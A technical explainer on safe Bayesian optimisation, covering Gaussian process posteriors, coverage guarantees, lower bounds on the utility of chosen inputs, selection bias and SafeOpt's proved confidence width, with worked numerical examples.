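# Conservative calibrated posteriors in safe Bayesian optimisation: how wider uncertainty bounds the utility of chosen inputs

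## The surrogate model, utility and safety in Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of a system when each trial takes a lot of time or money and the function linking settings to results has no known formula. Engineers use it to tune robot controllers, and machine-learning researchers use it to choose the settings of a training run. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) report in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* that Google's tuning service Vizier, which relies on Bayesian optimisation, has optimised parameters for more than 70 million problems.

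Bayesian optimisation saves trials by using a statistical model of the unknown function, called the surrogate, to pick each new trial. The surrogate gives an estimate and a margin of error for every setting. If the margins are too narrow, the method overrates some settings and, where a bad setting can break a robot or hurt a patient, treats dangerous settings as safe. Safe Bayesian optimisation tries to rule out this second error, usually by widening the margins.

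### The loop

Here f is the unknown function and x is a setting, or input. *Bayesian Optimization* (Garnett, 2023) describes a cycle in which the algorithm first fits the surrogate to the data so far. It then scores the candidate inputs with an acquisition function, a formula that estimates how useful a trial at x would be, and chooses the input with the highest score. The experimenter runs a trial at that input, records a noisy result, y = f(x) + noise, and adds the new pair to the data. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out. This replaces one hard optimisation with a series of easy ones, because the acquisition function takes almost no resources to compute, while evaluating f takes a lot.

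Stenger and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a cart that balances a pendulum. They tune one number in its controller, and each trial is a 30-second run. After three random trials, the algorithm chooses the rest, and by its tenth choice the surrogate predicts the best value accurately despite substantial noise.

As an invented example, let f be a score between 0 and 1. At one candidate input, the surrogate's estimate is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise in each reading also has a standard deviation of 0.05, and any input with a true score below 0.6 is unsafe. Figures worked out for this candidate are calculated from these values using the formulas.

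### What a Gaussian process computes

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP). Of the 110 hardware studies that Stenger and colleagues reviewed, they found only one that used something else. A GP assigns a joint normal distribution to the values of f at any finite set of inputs. It has two ingredients: a prior mean, which practitioners often set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between f(x) and f(x′). A common kernel is

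k(x, x′) = v · exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

where v is the prior variance and ℓ, the length scale, sets how far apart two inputs can be before their scores have little to do with each other.

Suppose the data are readings y₁, …, yₜ with independent normal noise of variance σ². Write y for the list of readings, K for the matrix of covariances among the inputs already tried, c(x) for the list of covariances between f(x) and f at those inputs, and I for the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior for f(x), meaning its distribution given the data, is normal with

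μ(x) = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

s²(x) = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the readings. The variance is the prior variance minus the part that the data account for.

Both formulas become much simpler for one further reading y at x itself. If the posterior there has mean μ and variance s², the update is

new mean = μ + w(y − μ), with w = s² / (s² + σ²)

new variance = (1 − w)s²

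For the candidate, w is one half. A reading of 0.7 moves the mean from 0.8 to 0.75 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.035. A much more surprising reading of 0.5 moves the mean to 0.65, but the standard deviation still falls to 0.035 because y does not appear in the variance formula. As long as the kernel and the noise level stay fixed, no reading can widen a GP's margins. Refitting the kernel to the data can widen them, but Stenger and colleagues caution that the standard estimates can be poor when data are few, as they usually are early in a run.

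The posterior for f(x) differs from the predictive distribution, which describes the next reading y and has the same mean but a larger variance, s² + σ². At the candidate, a 95 per cent interval for f(x) runs from 0.70 to 0.90, while one for y runs from 0.66 to 0.94. Repeated trials at x shrink the interval for f(x) towards zero width, but the interval for y stays at least as wide as the noise alone would make it.

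Safety and utility depend on f(x), but the experimenter observes only y. A method that checks its intervals against observed values of y therefore tests the predictive distribution, and needs a further step to infer f(x). Kim, Zecchin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Localized Online Conformal Prediction*, call that step denoising. They also use "likelihood" to mean the predictive distribution, so their "calibrated likelihood" is a corrected distribution for y.

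### Utility and acquisition value

A utility u(x, f(x)) is a number for how good it is to evaluate x if the true value there is f(x). Since f(x) is unknown, the algorithm averages the utility over the posterior, and the result is the acquisition value:

a(x) = ∫ u(x, f) p(f | data) df

A utility is monotone if it never falls as f(x) rises. This matters for safety because a lower bound on f(x) then gives a lower bound on the utility.

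Expected improvement, perhaps the most widely used acquisition function, starts from the best value found so far, b. Its utility is max(f(x) − b, 0), which is zero up to b and rises one for one above it, so it is monotone. For a GP the average has a closed form,

a(x) = (μ − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (μ − b)/s

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. With b = 0.75, the candidate's expected improvement is 0.054. Garnett shows that the formula increases in s as well as in μ. Doubling the candidate's standard deviation to 0.1 lifts the value to 0.070, although the estimate itself has not moved.

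When observations are noisy, b is unknown too. One option is to use the highest reading, which noise has probably inflated. Another is to use the highest posterior mean among the inputs tried. Garnett describes the choice as unsettled, with Picheny and colleagues dismissing the highest reading as naive, and Nguyen and colleagues calling it standard and finding that it worked better.

The upper confidence bound is μ + βs, where the width factor β is a number of standard deviations. With β = 2, the candidate's bound is 0.9. Garnett derives the bound as a quantile, the value that f(x) stays below with a chosen probability (97.7 per cent for β = 2). The bound is also the average of the utility u = f(x) + βs(x), because the bonus βs(x) does not depend on f(x). This utility rises one for one with f(x), but many sensible utilities are not monotone in f(x). An engineer who wants a score of exactly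 0.7 might use minus the distance between f(x) and 0.7, which falls as f(x) rises above 0.7.

### The safety requirement

The standard requirement is that f(x) ≥ h for every input the algorithm tries, where h is a fixed threshold. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, trace it to the 2015 paper that introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind. In their examples, f is a patient's comfort under a treatment setting or the performance of a controller. When a system has several safety quantities apart from the objective, the algorithm in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) requires each to meet its own threshold.

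Because f is unknown, the algorithm uses the lower end of an interval, L(x) = μ(x) − βs(x), and classifies x as safe when L(x) ≥ h. The candidate meets this condition for any β up to 4.

Before there are any data, the lower bound is usually too low everywhere for any input to qualify as safe. Safe methods therefore start from a non-empty set S₀ of inputs already known to be safe, such as a controller setting that has run for years. Trials near the edge of the safe region narrow the intervals just beyond it, and the region grows, though it may not grow far. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes how a badly chosen S₀, combined with a cautious exploration setting, can leave the search stuck at the best point of the small region it reached.

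### Calibrated, conservative and sharp

A surrogate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 5 per cent of the true values fall outside its 95 per cent intervals. If only 2 per cent fall outside, the surrogate is conservative, and if 12 per cent do, it is overconfident.

It is easy to make a surrogate conservative without making it useful. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains the score but gives no information about it. A useful surrogate must also be sharp, meaning that its intervals are narrow, because a safe method cannot explore without narrow intervals. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) reports separate measures of sharpness and calibration. Over twelve iterations, the average width of the 95 per cent intervals fell from about 0.69 to 0.20, and the region certified as safe grew by about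 28 per cent.

Safety requires less than calibration, because only overestimating safety does harm. According to *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), a system that changes over time stays safe even if its true behaviour lies outside the model's uncertainty set, as long as the worst case in the set is at least as bad as what really happens. For the candidate with β = 2, the interval runs from 0.7 to 0.9. True scores of 0.95 and 0.65 both fall outside it, but the input is safe in either case because the requirement is a score of at least 0.6.

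### Four kinds of coverage

The coverage of an interval is how often it contains the true value. There are four common ways to measure coverage, and a guarantee for one does not necessarily imply a guarantee for another.

| Coverage | What holds | What "how often" ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | The interval at one input and one round, both fixed in advance, contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ | Repetitions of the data (for a Bayesian, also the possible functions f) |
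| Uniform | The intervals at all inputs and all rounds contain f together, with probability at least 1 − δ | Repetitions of the whole run |
| Marginal | The interval at a randomly drawn input contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α | Random inputs as well as random data |
| Long-run | The share of rounds with a miss settles at or below α | The rounds of a single run |

A GP's standard deviation measures uncertainty at one input at a time. SafeOpt's safety proof needs confidence intervals that hold simultaneously for all inputs and rounds, because one wrong interval can be enough to make the algorithm evaluate an unsafe input. Fiedler and colleagues also stress that the safety setting treats f as fixed and only the data as random, whereas the GP posterior treats f as random.

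Intervals that hold uniformly can be much wider than pointwise ones. With 100 inputs and 50 rounds, there are 5,000 intervals. If the surrogate is exactly right, giving each interval a one in 100,000 chance of missing is enough to keep the chance of even one miss below 5 per cent. That requires β = 4.42, compared with 1.96 for a single 95 per cent interval. The candidate's lower bound drops from 0.70 to 0.58, so an input that looked comfortably safe is now excluded. The calculation is rough, because scores at neighbouring inputs are correlated and their misses overlap, but it shows why practitioners are tempted to use narrower intervals. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants has used a heuristic width, and so has lost the theoretical guarantee.

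Marginal and long-run coverage are easier to achieve. Standard forms of conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from a model's past errors, are designed to provide these two. Marginal coverage is weak here because Bayesian optimisation chooses inputs with high acquisition values instead of drawing them at random. Long-run coverage is better because it counts misses at the inputs the algorithm chose, but it does not restrict when they occur. A miss rate of 10 per cent over 200 rounds permits 20 misses, which could be consecutive.

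### Two ways for the model to be wrong

All the formulas assume that the kernel and the noise model are right. Kim and colleagues list the usual ways these assumptions fail: the true function may be rougher or smoother than the GP assumes, and the noise may be non-normal or vary with the input. Any such mismatch is called misspecification.

A surrogate that assumes too long a length scale can underestimate the chance of an unsafe score. Suppose the prior mean is 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 0.2, and many repeated trials have pinned down the score at a nearby input as 0.81. If the candidate lies about a quarter of the assumed length scale away, the GP formulas give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the chance of a score below 0.6 is about 3 in 100,000. If the true length scale is half the assumed one, the correct mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is 0.095. The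 chance of an unsafe score is then about 3.5 per cent, more than a thousand times higher. Assuming too short a length scale makes the intervals too wide and slows the search.

Noise that varies with the input causes a different problem, because a surrogate can be calibrated on average but overconfident where the algorithm samples most. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that the confidence intervals behind SafeOpt come from proofs for noise with the same spread everywhere. Suppose the surrogate uses a noise level of 0.05 throughout, while the true level is 0.02 at four fifths of the inputs and 0.12 at the rest, and that the posterior for f is correct, with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every input. The surrogate's 90 per cent predictive intervals then miss 3 per cent of readings in the quiet region and 37 per cent in the noisy one.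 The average miss rate over all inputs is 9.9 per cent, close to the nominal 10 per cent, so the surrogate would pass a calibration test on random inputs. But if the high scores lie in the noisy fifth, the algorithm will spend most of its trials there, and more than a third of those readings will fall outside their intervals. Kim and colleagues give this unevenness as their reason for calibrating region by region.

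The posterior for f soon becomes wrong too. After one reading in the noisy region, the surrogate's standard deviation for f(x) falls from 0.05 to 0.035, as before. But the update gave the reading a weight of one half when it should have been about 0.15, and the typical error of the new estimate is 0.065. The trial therefore made the estimate worse while shrinking the margin. A lower bound two standard deviations below the mean should fail about 2 per cent of the time, but this one fails about 14 per cent of the time.

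## How a confidence set bounds the utility of a chosen input

A lower bound on the score gives a lower bound on the utility in one step. If f(x) ≥ L(x) and the utility is monotone, then

u(x, f(x)) ≥ u(x, L(x))

because raising the score from L(x) to f(x) cannot lower the utility. The algorithm can compute the right-hand side before it runs the trial. For the candidate with β = 2, L(x) is 0.70. If the utility is simply the score, u = f, the trial yields at least 0.70 unless the true score lies below the interval.

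Simeone (2026) proves a general version in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*. Suppose a set contains an unknown quantity with probability at least 1 − α, and an agent picks the action whose worst utility over that set is highest. The agent then receives at least that worst-case utility with probability at least 1 − α, because whenever the set contains the true value, the utility is no lower than the worst one in the set. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, call a bound of this kind a utility certificate.

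### From a single trial to an average

The direct bound leaves out what happens on a miss. If the utility always lies between u_min and u_max, a miss can push it below u(x, L(x)) by at most u_max − u_min. Let δ be the probability that f(x) < L(x) at the chosen input. Averaging over hits and misses gives

E[u(x, f(x))] ≥ E[u(x, L(x))] − δ(u_max − u_min)

The meaning of δ and the expectations depends on what is treated as random. For a Bayesian who has already seen the data, x and L(x) are fixed and f(x) is random, so δ is a posterior probability and the expectation on the right drops out. In the SafeOpt proofs, f is fixed and the noise is random, so the readings, L and often the choice of x vary between runs. Both expectations and δ are then taken over repetitions of the run up to that round. The two values of δ can differ. For example, the posterior probability that the bound fails can be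 2 per cent for a function on which it fails in half of all runs. The inequality is valid only if δ and the expectations are taken over the same randomness.

With the data fixed, the bound can be a little tighter, because a miss then lowers the utility by at most u(x, L(x)) − u_min. For the candidate with β = 2, this raises the bound from 0.677 to 0.684. Across repeated runs, the bound needs the full subtraction, because misses tend to happen in the runs where noise has raised L(x), and a miss can lower the utility most in those runs.

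### Which misses matter

Only a score below L(x) can violate the bound, since a score above U(x) is better than the bound requires. Under a normal posterior with β = 2, the score falls outside the interval 4.6 per cent of the time, but only the half of those cases below L(x), 2.3 per cent, counts towards δ. Halving the rate requires knowing that the misses split evenly between the two sides. If a calibration procedure only caps the total miss rate at 5 per cent, all the misses could fall below L(x), so δ has to be 5 per cent.

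If the utility falls as f(x) rises, as it would if f were fuel consumption, the upper end of the confidence set gives the lower bound on utility, u(x, f(x)) ≥ u(x, U(x)). This bound can fail only if f(x) exceeds U(x). If f also has a minimum safe value, the system needs both ends, L(x) for safety and U(x) for utility.

When the utility is not monotone, its lowest value can occur anywhere in the interval, so the bound has to use the minimum over the whole interval. For example, an engineer might want a score of exactly 0.7, with a utility of minus the distance from it, when the interval runs from L(x) = 0.70 to 0.90. The utility at L(x) is zero, the highest possible, so almost every outcome would fall below a bound calculated there. The correct lower bound is −0.2, the utility at 0.90.

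The utility is less likely to fall below −0.2 than the interval's coverage suggests. It does so only if the score is above 0.90 or below 0.50, which has a probability of 2.3 per cent, not 4.6. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, among all sets with a given coverage, the one that guarantees the most utility consists of every outcome whose utility under the chosen action reaches some cut-off. That set is the interval from 0.50 to 0.90 for the engineer, and everything above L(x) for a monotone utility.

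### Choosing the width

With u = f, the utility ranges from 0 to 1, so a miss costs at most 1. If the surrogate is right, δ = Φ(−β), and the candidate's expected utility is at least

0.8 − 0.05β − Φ(−β)

At β = 0 the lower bound is the posterior mean. The score falls below it half the time, and the guarantee is only 0.30. Widening the interval lowers L(x) by 0.05 per unit of β and reduces the miss probability at a rate of φ(β), which is much larger at first. The two rates are equal at β = 2.04, where φ(β) = 0.05 and the guarantee peaks at 0.677. Widening the interval further lowers the guarantee, because hardly any misses remain to prevent.

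The table gives the guarantee for several widths. The last two columns show the values that would be correct if the true standard deviation were 0.1 but the surrogate's estimate were 0.05.

| β | L(x) | Miss probability, true s = 0.05 | Guarantee | Miss probability, true s = 0.1 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.300 | 50% | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 15.9% | 0.591 | 30.9% | 0.441 |
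| 2 | 0.70 | 2.3% | 0.677 | 15.9% | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.13% | 0.649 | 6.7% | 0.583 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.003% | 0.600 | 2.3% | 0.577 |

Even the peak, 0.677, is well below the surrogate's expected score of 0.8, but it depends on much less of the model. The figure of 0.8 depends on the mean being right, whereas 0.677 requires only that the score falls below 0.70 no more than 2.3 per cent of the time. The distribution can have any shape on either side of 0.70.

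The best width depends on how much utility a miss can lose. In general, the best β satisfies φ(β) = s / (u_max − u_min). If a score below 0.6 breaks a machine, and the engineer assigns that outcome a utility of −100, the range grows from 1 to 101. The best β rises only to about 3.7, because the normal distribution's tail shrinks quickly, and the guarantee is then 0.604. The small increase in β depends on the tail being normal.

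### When the true spread is twice the reported one

At β = 2, a surrogate standard deviation of s = 0.05 gives a lower bound of 0.70 and a 2.3 per cent chance that the score falls below it. If the true standard deviation is 0.1, then 0.70 is only one standard deviation below the mean, and the score falls below it 16 per cent of the time rather than 2.3. The chance of a score below the safety threshold also rises, to 2.3 per cent.

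With u = f, the expected score is still about 0.8, so the lower bound of 0.677 happens to hold, although the argument for it now supports only 0.541. The bound can fail for other utilities. If the utility is 1 when the score reaches 0.70 and 0 otherwise, as it might be for a part that has to pass an inspection, the surrogate's lower bound on expected utility is 0.977, but the true value is 0.841.

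The table also shows that raising β from 2 to 3 lowers the guaranteed utility by 0.028 if the surrogate is right, but raises it by more, 0.042, if the true spread is double. An engineer who doubts the surrogate therefore has a reason to set β above the peak at 2.04, but only up to a point. With the doubled spread, the best β is 3.3.

### Why optimisers find inflated estimates

So far δ has been the probability of a miss at the chosen input. Most intervals only guarantee a miss probability for an input fixed in advance. The probability at the chosen input can be much higher because the algorithm picks inputs that look good, and some look good only because the surrogate overestimates them. Overestimates are therefore more common among chosen inputs than among inputs in general.

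Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler (2006). In their simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest estimate averages 0.85. The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than they first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation and found that when the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

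The 2026 paper *Valuing Winners* distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its own true value from the gap between that estimate and the best true value available. A utility bound concerns the winner's own true value, because that is what the trial will deliver.

An invented case shows how much damage selection can do to a lower bound. Suppose the candidate is the best of 100 inputs, each tried once, with noise of 0.05. Their true scores are independent and normal, with a mean of 0.63 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The surrogate has the right mean and noise level, but its prior standard deviation is 0.2, four times too large. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average amount by which the best of K readings overstates its true value:

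overstatement = (1 − r) · σ_y · κ

Here r is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from real differences, σ_y is the standard deviation of the readings, and κ is the average maximum of K standard normal draws, about 2.51 for K = 100. In this case r is one half and σ_y is 0.071, so the best reading is too high by 0.089 on average.

The surrogate pulls each reading only 6 per cent of the way towards 0.63, because its prior allows for large differences between inputs. The winner therefore has an average posterior mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of just under 0.05, like the candidate in the running example, but its true score averages only 0.72. The lower bound with β = 2 fails 2.0 per cent of the time at an input picked in advance, slightly below the nominal 2.3 per cent, but about 31 per cent of the time at the winner.

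Selection biases accepted readings upward even with a single candidate if the algorithm applies a filter. Suppose an input has a true score of 0.55, below the safety threshold of 0.6, and the algorithm accepts it whenever one reading, with a noise standard deviation of 0.05, is at least 0.6. It accepts the input 16 per cent of the time. By the calculation in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the accepted readings are too high by 1.53 noise standard deviations on average, or 0.076.

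### When a correct posterior is enough

One argument for ignoring selection altogether is that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity before or after seeing the data. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes this argument from the statistician Philip Dawid. For the 100 inputs, a surrogate with the correct prior standard deviation of 0.05 would pull each reading halfway to 0.63. Its lower bound with β = 2 would then fail 2.3 per cent of the time at the winner, as at every other input.

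The argument is sound, but it depends on the prior. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) confirms that with the right prior, the winner's 1 − α interval covers with probability exactly 1 − α. That probability is an average over all the functions the prior could produce. Coverage at the winner can still fall short for a fixed function, which is the case SafeOpt's safety proofs address. If the prior were known to be right, there would also be little reason to widen the intervals.

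### Coverage at every input and round

In the basic setting of Simeone and of Kiyani and colleagues, one unknown outcome determines the utility of every action, whereas in Bayesian optimisation each input has its own unknown score. One can extend the argument by treating the whole function f as the unknown, but the confidence set then needs uniform coverage. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) instead requires the certificate to hold for the outcome of the action taken.

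Coverage at each input separately is a much weaker guarantee than uniform coverage, which requires all the bounds to hold at once. If 100 independent candidates each have a 5 per cent chance of a miss, the chance that at least one bound fails is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 per cent, and on average five fail. The algorithm may not pick an input whose bound fails, but a selection rule could nearly always do so without violating the 5 per cent guarantee at each input.

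Uniform coverage removes the problem because it leaves nothing for the selection rule to exploit. If the lower bounds at all inputs and rounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, then with that probability

u(xₜ, f(xₜ)) ≥ u(xₜ, Lₜ(xₜ)) in every round t

where xₜ is the input chosen in round t and Lₜ is the lower bound at that time. The choice of xₜ can depend on past readings in any way at all. The same δ also covers the average over the run: the expected average utility is at least the expected average of u(xₜ, Lₜ(xₜ)), minus δ(u_max − u_min).

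The guarantee must cover every input in every round. Bounds that hold at all inputs in one round protect only that round's choice, and over 50 rounds a 1 per cent chance of failure in each could add up to 50 per cent. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) therefore requires safety with high probability over the entire sequence of experiments. Garnett describes the usual way to achieve this in a Bayesian analysis, which is to give later rounds ever smaller shares of the failure probability so that the total stays below δ however long the run lasts.

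A confidence set requires wider intervals, as with the 5,000 intervals that needed β = 4.42. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* describes an established bound of this type as highly conservative because it widens with the number of inputs.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Optimization*, Tuo and Wang (2020) measured the coverage and width of nominal 95 per cent intervals for the highest value of f, built after a run. The ordinary GP interval covered that value at most 82 per cent of the time. Their uniform interval, which is valid for any input-selection rule and any stopping rule, covered it almost every time but was about five times as wide. Such high coverage means the uniform interval is wider than a 95 per cent interval needs to be, and Tuo and Wang acknowledge that the inequalities behind it may not be tight.

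Fiedler and colleagues tested the common choice of β = 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each. On average, the true function left its interval at one or more inputs in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, close to the largest possible for that average, so the bound must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others. The average is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate for any one function. The test was severe because the readings came from inputs between 0 and 1 while the check ran from −2 to 2, so some of the failures may have been far from any data. A second experiment avoided this problem by counting the runs in which SafeOpt tried an unsafe input. With β = 2 and random safe starting points on one such function, this happened in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

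Some options lie between the two extremes. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, correct the interval for the winner alone, by an amount that depends on how strong the selection is. Conformal methods can also correct for selection. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that coverage on points picked for being interesting may be far below the nominal rate, and corrects this by computing the width only from past points that were also selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the resulting guarantee as coverage conditional on being selected. This is harder in Bayesian optimisation, which selects one input per round with a rule that changes as the data arrive, so comparable past selections are scarce.

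### A long-run guarantee on the chosen inputs

A different approach is to count misses only at the inputs the algorithm chose. Suppose that in a run of T rounds, the share of rounds with f(xₜ) < Lₜ(xₜ) is at most α. Each hit satisfies the direct bound, and each miss falls short of it by at most u_max − u_min. Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives

average of u(xₜ, f(xₜ)) ≥ average of u(xₜ, Lₜ(xₜ)) − α(u_max − u_min)

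This inequality uses no probability or prior, and it holds however the inputs are selected because the count covers the selected inputs. If the lower bounds average 0.70 over 200 rounds and 20 of them fail, the average score is at least 0.60. A method that counts misses in the readings needs the denoising step before this result applies.

The bound on average utility has the same form as the one from uniform coverage, with α in place of δ, but the long-run guarantee is much weaker for safety. With uniform coverage and δ = 10 per cent, at least nine runs in ten have no misses, whereas a long-run miss rate of 10 per cent allows misses in every run, and any of them can be an unsafe trial. The long-run guarantee does allow narrower intervals and so a higher average of u(xₜ, Lₜ(xₜ)), which suits a system where a bad trial wastes time but does no lasting harm.

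A method can also easily reach a low long-run miss rate with useless intervals. It could set the lower bound to 0 in 180 of the 200 rounds, where the bound can never fail, and to 1 in the other 20, where the bound nearly always fails. Its miss rate would be at most 10 per cent. The lower bounds average 0.1 and the inequality subtracts 0.1, so the guaranteed average score is zero.

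## Widening by a proved factor: SafeOpt and its successors

If f stays inside its confidence sets at every input and in every round, every trial is safe and the direct utility bound always holds. SafeOpt obtains such sets by multiplying the GP's standard deviation by a width factor from a theorem. The theorem requires an upper bound on how rough f is, which users rarely have a way to find. Several later methods try to do without it.

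### How SafeOpt chooses each trial

SafeOpt works on a finite set of inputs, usually a grid. The user supplies the threshold h, the starting set S₀ and a Lipschitz constant Λ for f, which means that the scores at two inputs a distance d apart differ by at most Λd. Each round t has five steps.

1. Confidence sets. The algorithm computes μ(x) ± βs(x) at every input and keeps only the part that overlaps with the previous round's interval. The ends of what remains are Lₜ(x) and Uₜ(x).
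2. Safe set Sₜ. An input x′ joins the safe set if some input x already in it has Lₜ(x) − Λd(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Possible maximisers Mₜ. These are the safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set.
4. Possible expanders Gₜ. These are the safe inputs x with Uₜ(x) − Λd(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set, so that a very good result at x could certify x′.
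5. Choice. Among the possible maximisers and expanders, the algorithm tries the input with the widest interval.

Suppose Λ is 2 per unit of distance. With β = 2, the candidate's lower bound of 0.70 certifies every input within 0.05 of it, and its upper bound of 0.90 makes it a possible expander if any uncertified input lies within 0.15. Another safe input has an interval from 0.61 to 0.69. It cannot be the maximum, because 0.69 is below the candidate's lower bound, and it is a possible expander only if an uncertified input lies within 0.045. If both inputs qualify, SafeOpt tries the candidate because its interval is wider (0.20 compared with 0.08).

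Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that SafeOpt does not simply try the most uncertain input in the whole safe set because it would then use trials on inputs that are neither promising nor useful for expanding the set. In the early rounds the widest intervals usually lie at the edge of the safe set, so SafeOpt mostly expands it. Later it alternates between expanding the set and looking for the maximum. It finally recommends the safe input with the highest lower bound.

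A popular variant drops Λ and certifies each input by its own lower bound, L(x) ≥ h. Other variants simplify step 4, which is slow because it compares safe inputs with uncertified ones. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instead try the most uncertain input on the boundary of the safe set.

### The proved width factor

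The factor that most analyses of SafeOpt use comes from a 2017 theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

βₜ = B + R√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

- B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of f, which measures how rough f is relative to the kernel.
- R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R (mathematicians call such noise sub-Gaussian).
- γₜ₋₁ is the maximum information gain, the most that t − 1 readings could reveal about f if someone placed them as informatively as possible.
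- δ is the probability that the intervals fail at any input in any round.

The theorem also requires the GP's noise variance to be at least 1. In the running example, multiplying all scores by 20 meets this requirement. R becomes 1, and B stays the same if the kernel's variance grows to match.

The first term covers the error that arises because a GP pulls its estimate towards the prior mean, so the estimate would differ from f even if the readings contained no noise. This error is at most B·s(x), so each unit of B adds one posterior standard deviation to each side of every interval. The second term covers the noise in the readings.

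The norm limits both how far f can differ from the prior mean and how fast it can change. A function with norm B can differ from the prior mean by at most B prior standard deviations. With a prior mean of 0.5 and a prior standard deviation of 0.2, B = 2 therefore restricts scores to between 0.1 and 0.9. Under the kernel from the first section, a function with a norm of 1.03 can score 0.7 at two inputs half a length scale apart. To score 0.7 at one input and 0.3 at the other, it needs a norm of at least 4.1, or at least 8.1 if the inputs are a quarter of a length scale apart.

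The maximum information gain is awkward to compute, and it describes the best possible inputs instead of those the algorithm tried. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a version that needs only the data, which they derive from a thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/σ)√(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here σ² is the GP's noise variance, K is the covariance matrix of the inputs already tried, and det is the determinant. Half the logarithm of this determinant is the information actually gained from the readings. Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this factor Real-β-SafeOpt. Determinants of large matrices are slow to compute, but safe optimisation rarely involves more than a few dozen trials.

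With B = 2, δ = 5 per cent, a prior standard deviation of 0.2 and noise of 0.05, the formula gives β = 4.97 after one reading. Nine more readings at the same input raise β only to 5.3, because they add little information. Ten readings at inputs too far apart to be correlated give β = 7.9. The formula cannot give the common choice of β = 2 for any δ below 13.5 per cent, even with B = 0.

### From one event to a safe run

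The proof of safety needs only one event, that f(x) lies between Lₜ(x) and Uₜ(x) at all inputs and in all rounds. If it occurs, no step can add an unsafe input. The inputs in S₀ are safe by assumption. When step 2 adds x′ because of a safe input x,

f(x′) ≥ f(x) − Λd(x, x′) ≥ Lₜ(x) − Λd(x, x′) ≥ h

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz condition, the second from the event, and the third from the rule for joining the safe set. SafeOpt tries only inputs in the safe set, so every trial is safe when the event holds. The event has probability at least 1 − δ, so the chance of even one unsafe trial in the whole run is at most δ.

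The argument does not use steps 3 to 5, so other methods can replace them without losing safety. The theorem treats f as fixed, so, as Berkenkamp and colleagues point out, even an adversary could choose f, provided its norm does not exceed B.

Their theorem also promises that SafeOpt eventually finds a good input. After enough trials, the recommended input scores within a chosen tolerance ε of the best input that the algorithm could safely reach from S₀. Safe inputs on the far side of an unsafe gap may lie outside that region. In this reference's notation, n trials are enough once

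n / (βₙ²γₙ) ≥ C(N + 1) / ε²

where N is the number of inputs in the reachable region, C depends on the noise, and γₙ counts every reading if each trial measures several quantities. If γₙ stayed the same, doubling β would quadruple the number of trials.

The bound by Wang and colleagues for expanding the safe set grows even faster with β. With D tuning parameters and almost no noise, the number of trials that is sufficient under their theorem is roughly proportional to β to the power D. They tune six gains of an electric motor, so doubling β multiplies that number by about 64. Both results give sufficient numbers of trials, so a real run may need far fewer.

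### How a large factor stops exploration

Raising β from 2 to 5 reduces the candidate's lower bound from 0.70 to 0.55, so the input is no longer safe to try. With u = f, the direct bound on its utility also falls by 0.15.

One trial at the candidate would probably settle whether it is safe. The trial would cut the standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.035, and if the mean stayed at 0.8, the lower bound at β = 5 would rise to 0.62. But SafeOpt cannot run that trial, because the candidate is not yet in the safe set. It has to use trials at neighbouring inputs, which give less information about the candidate.

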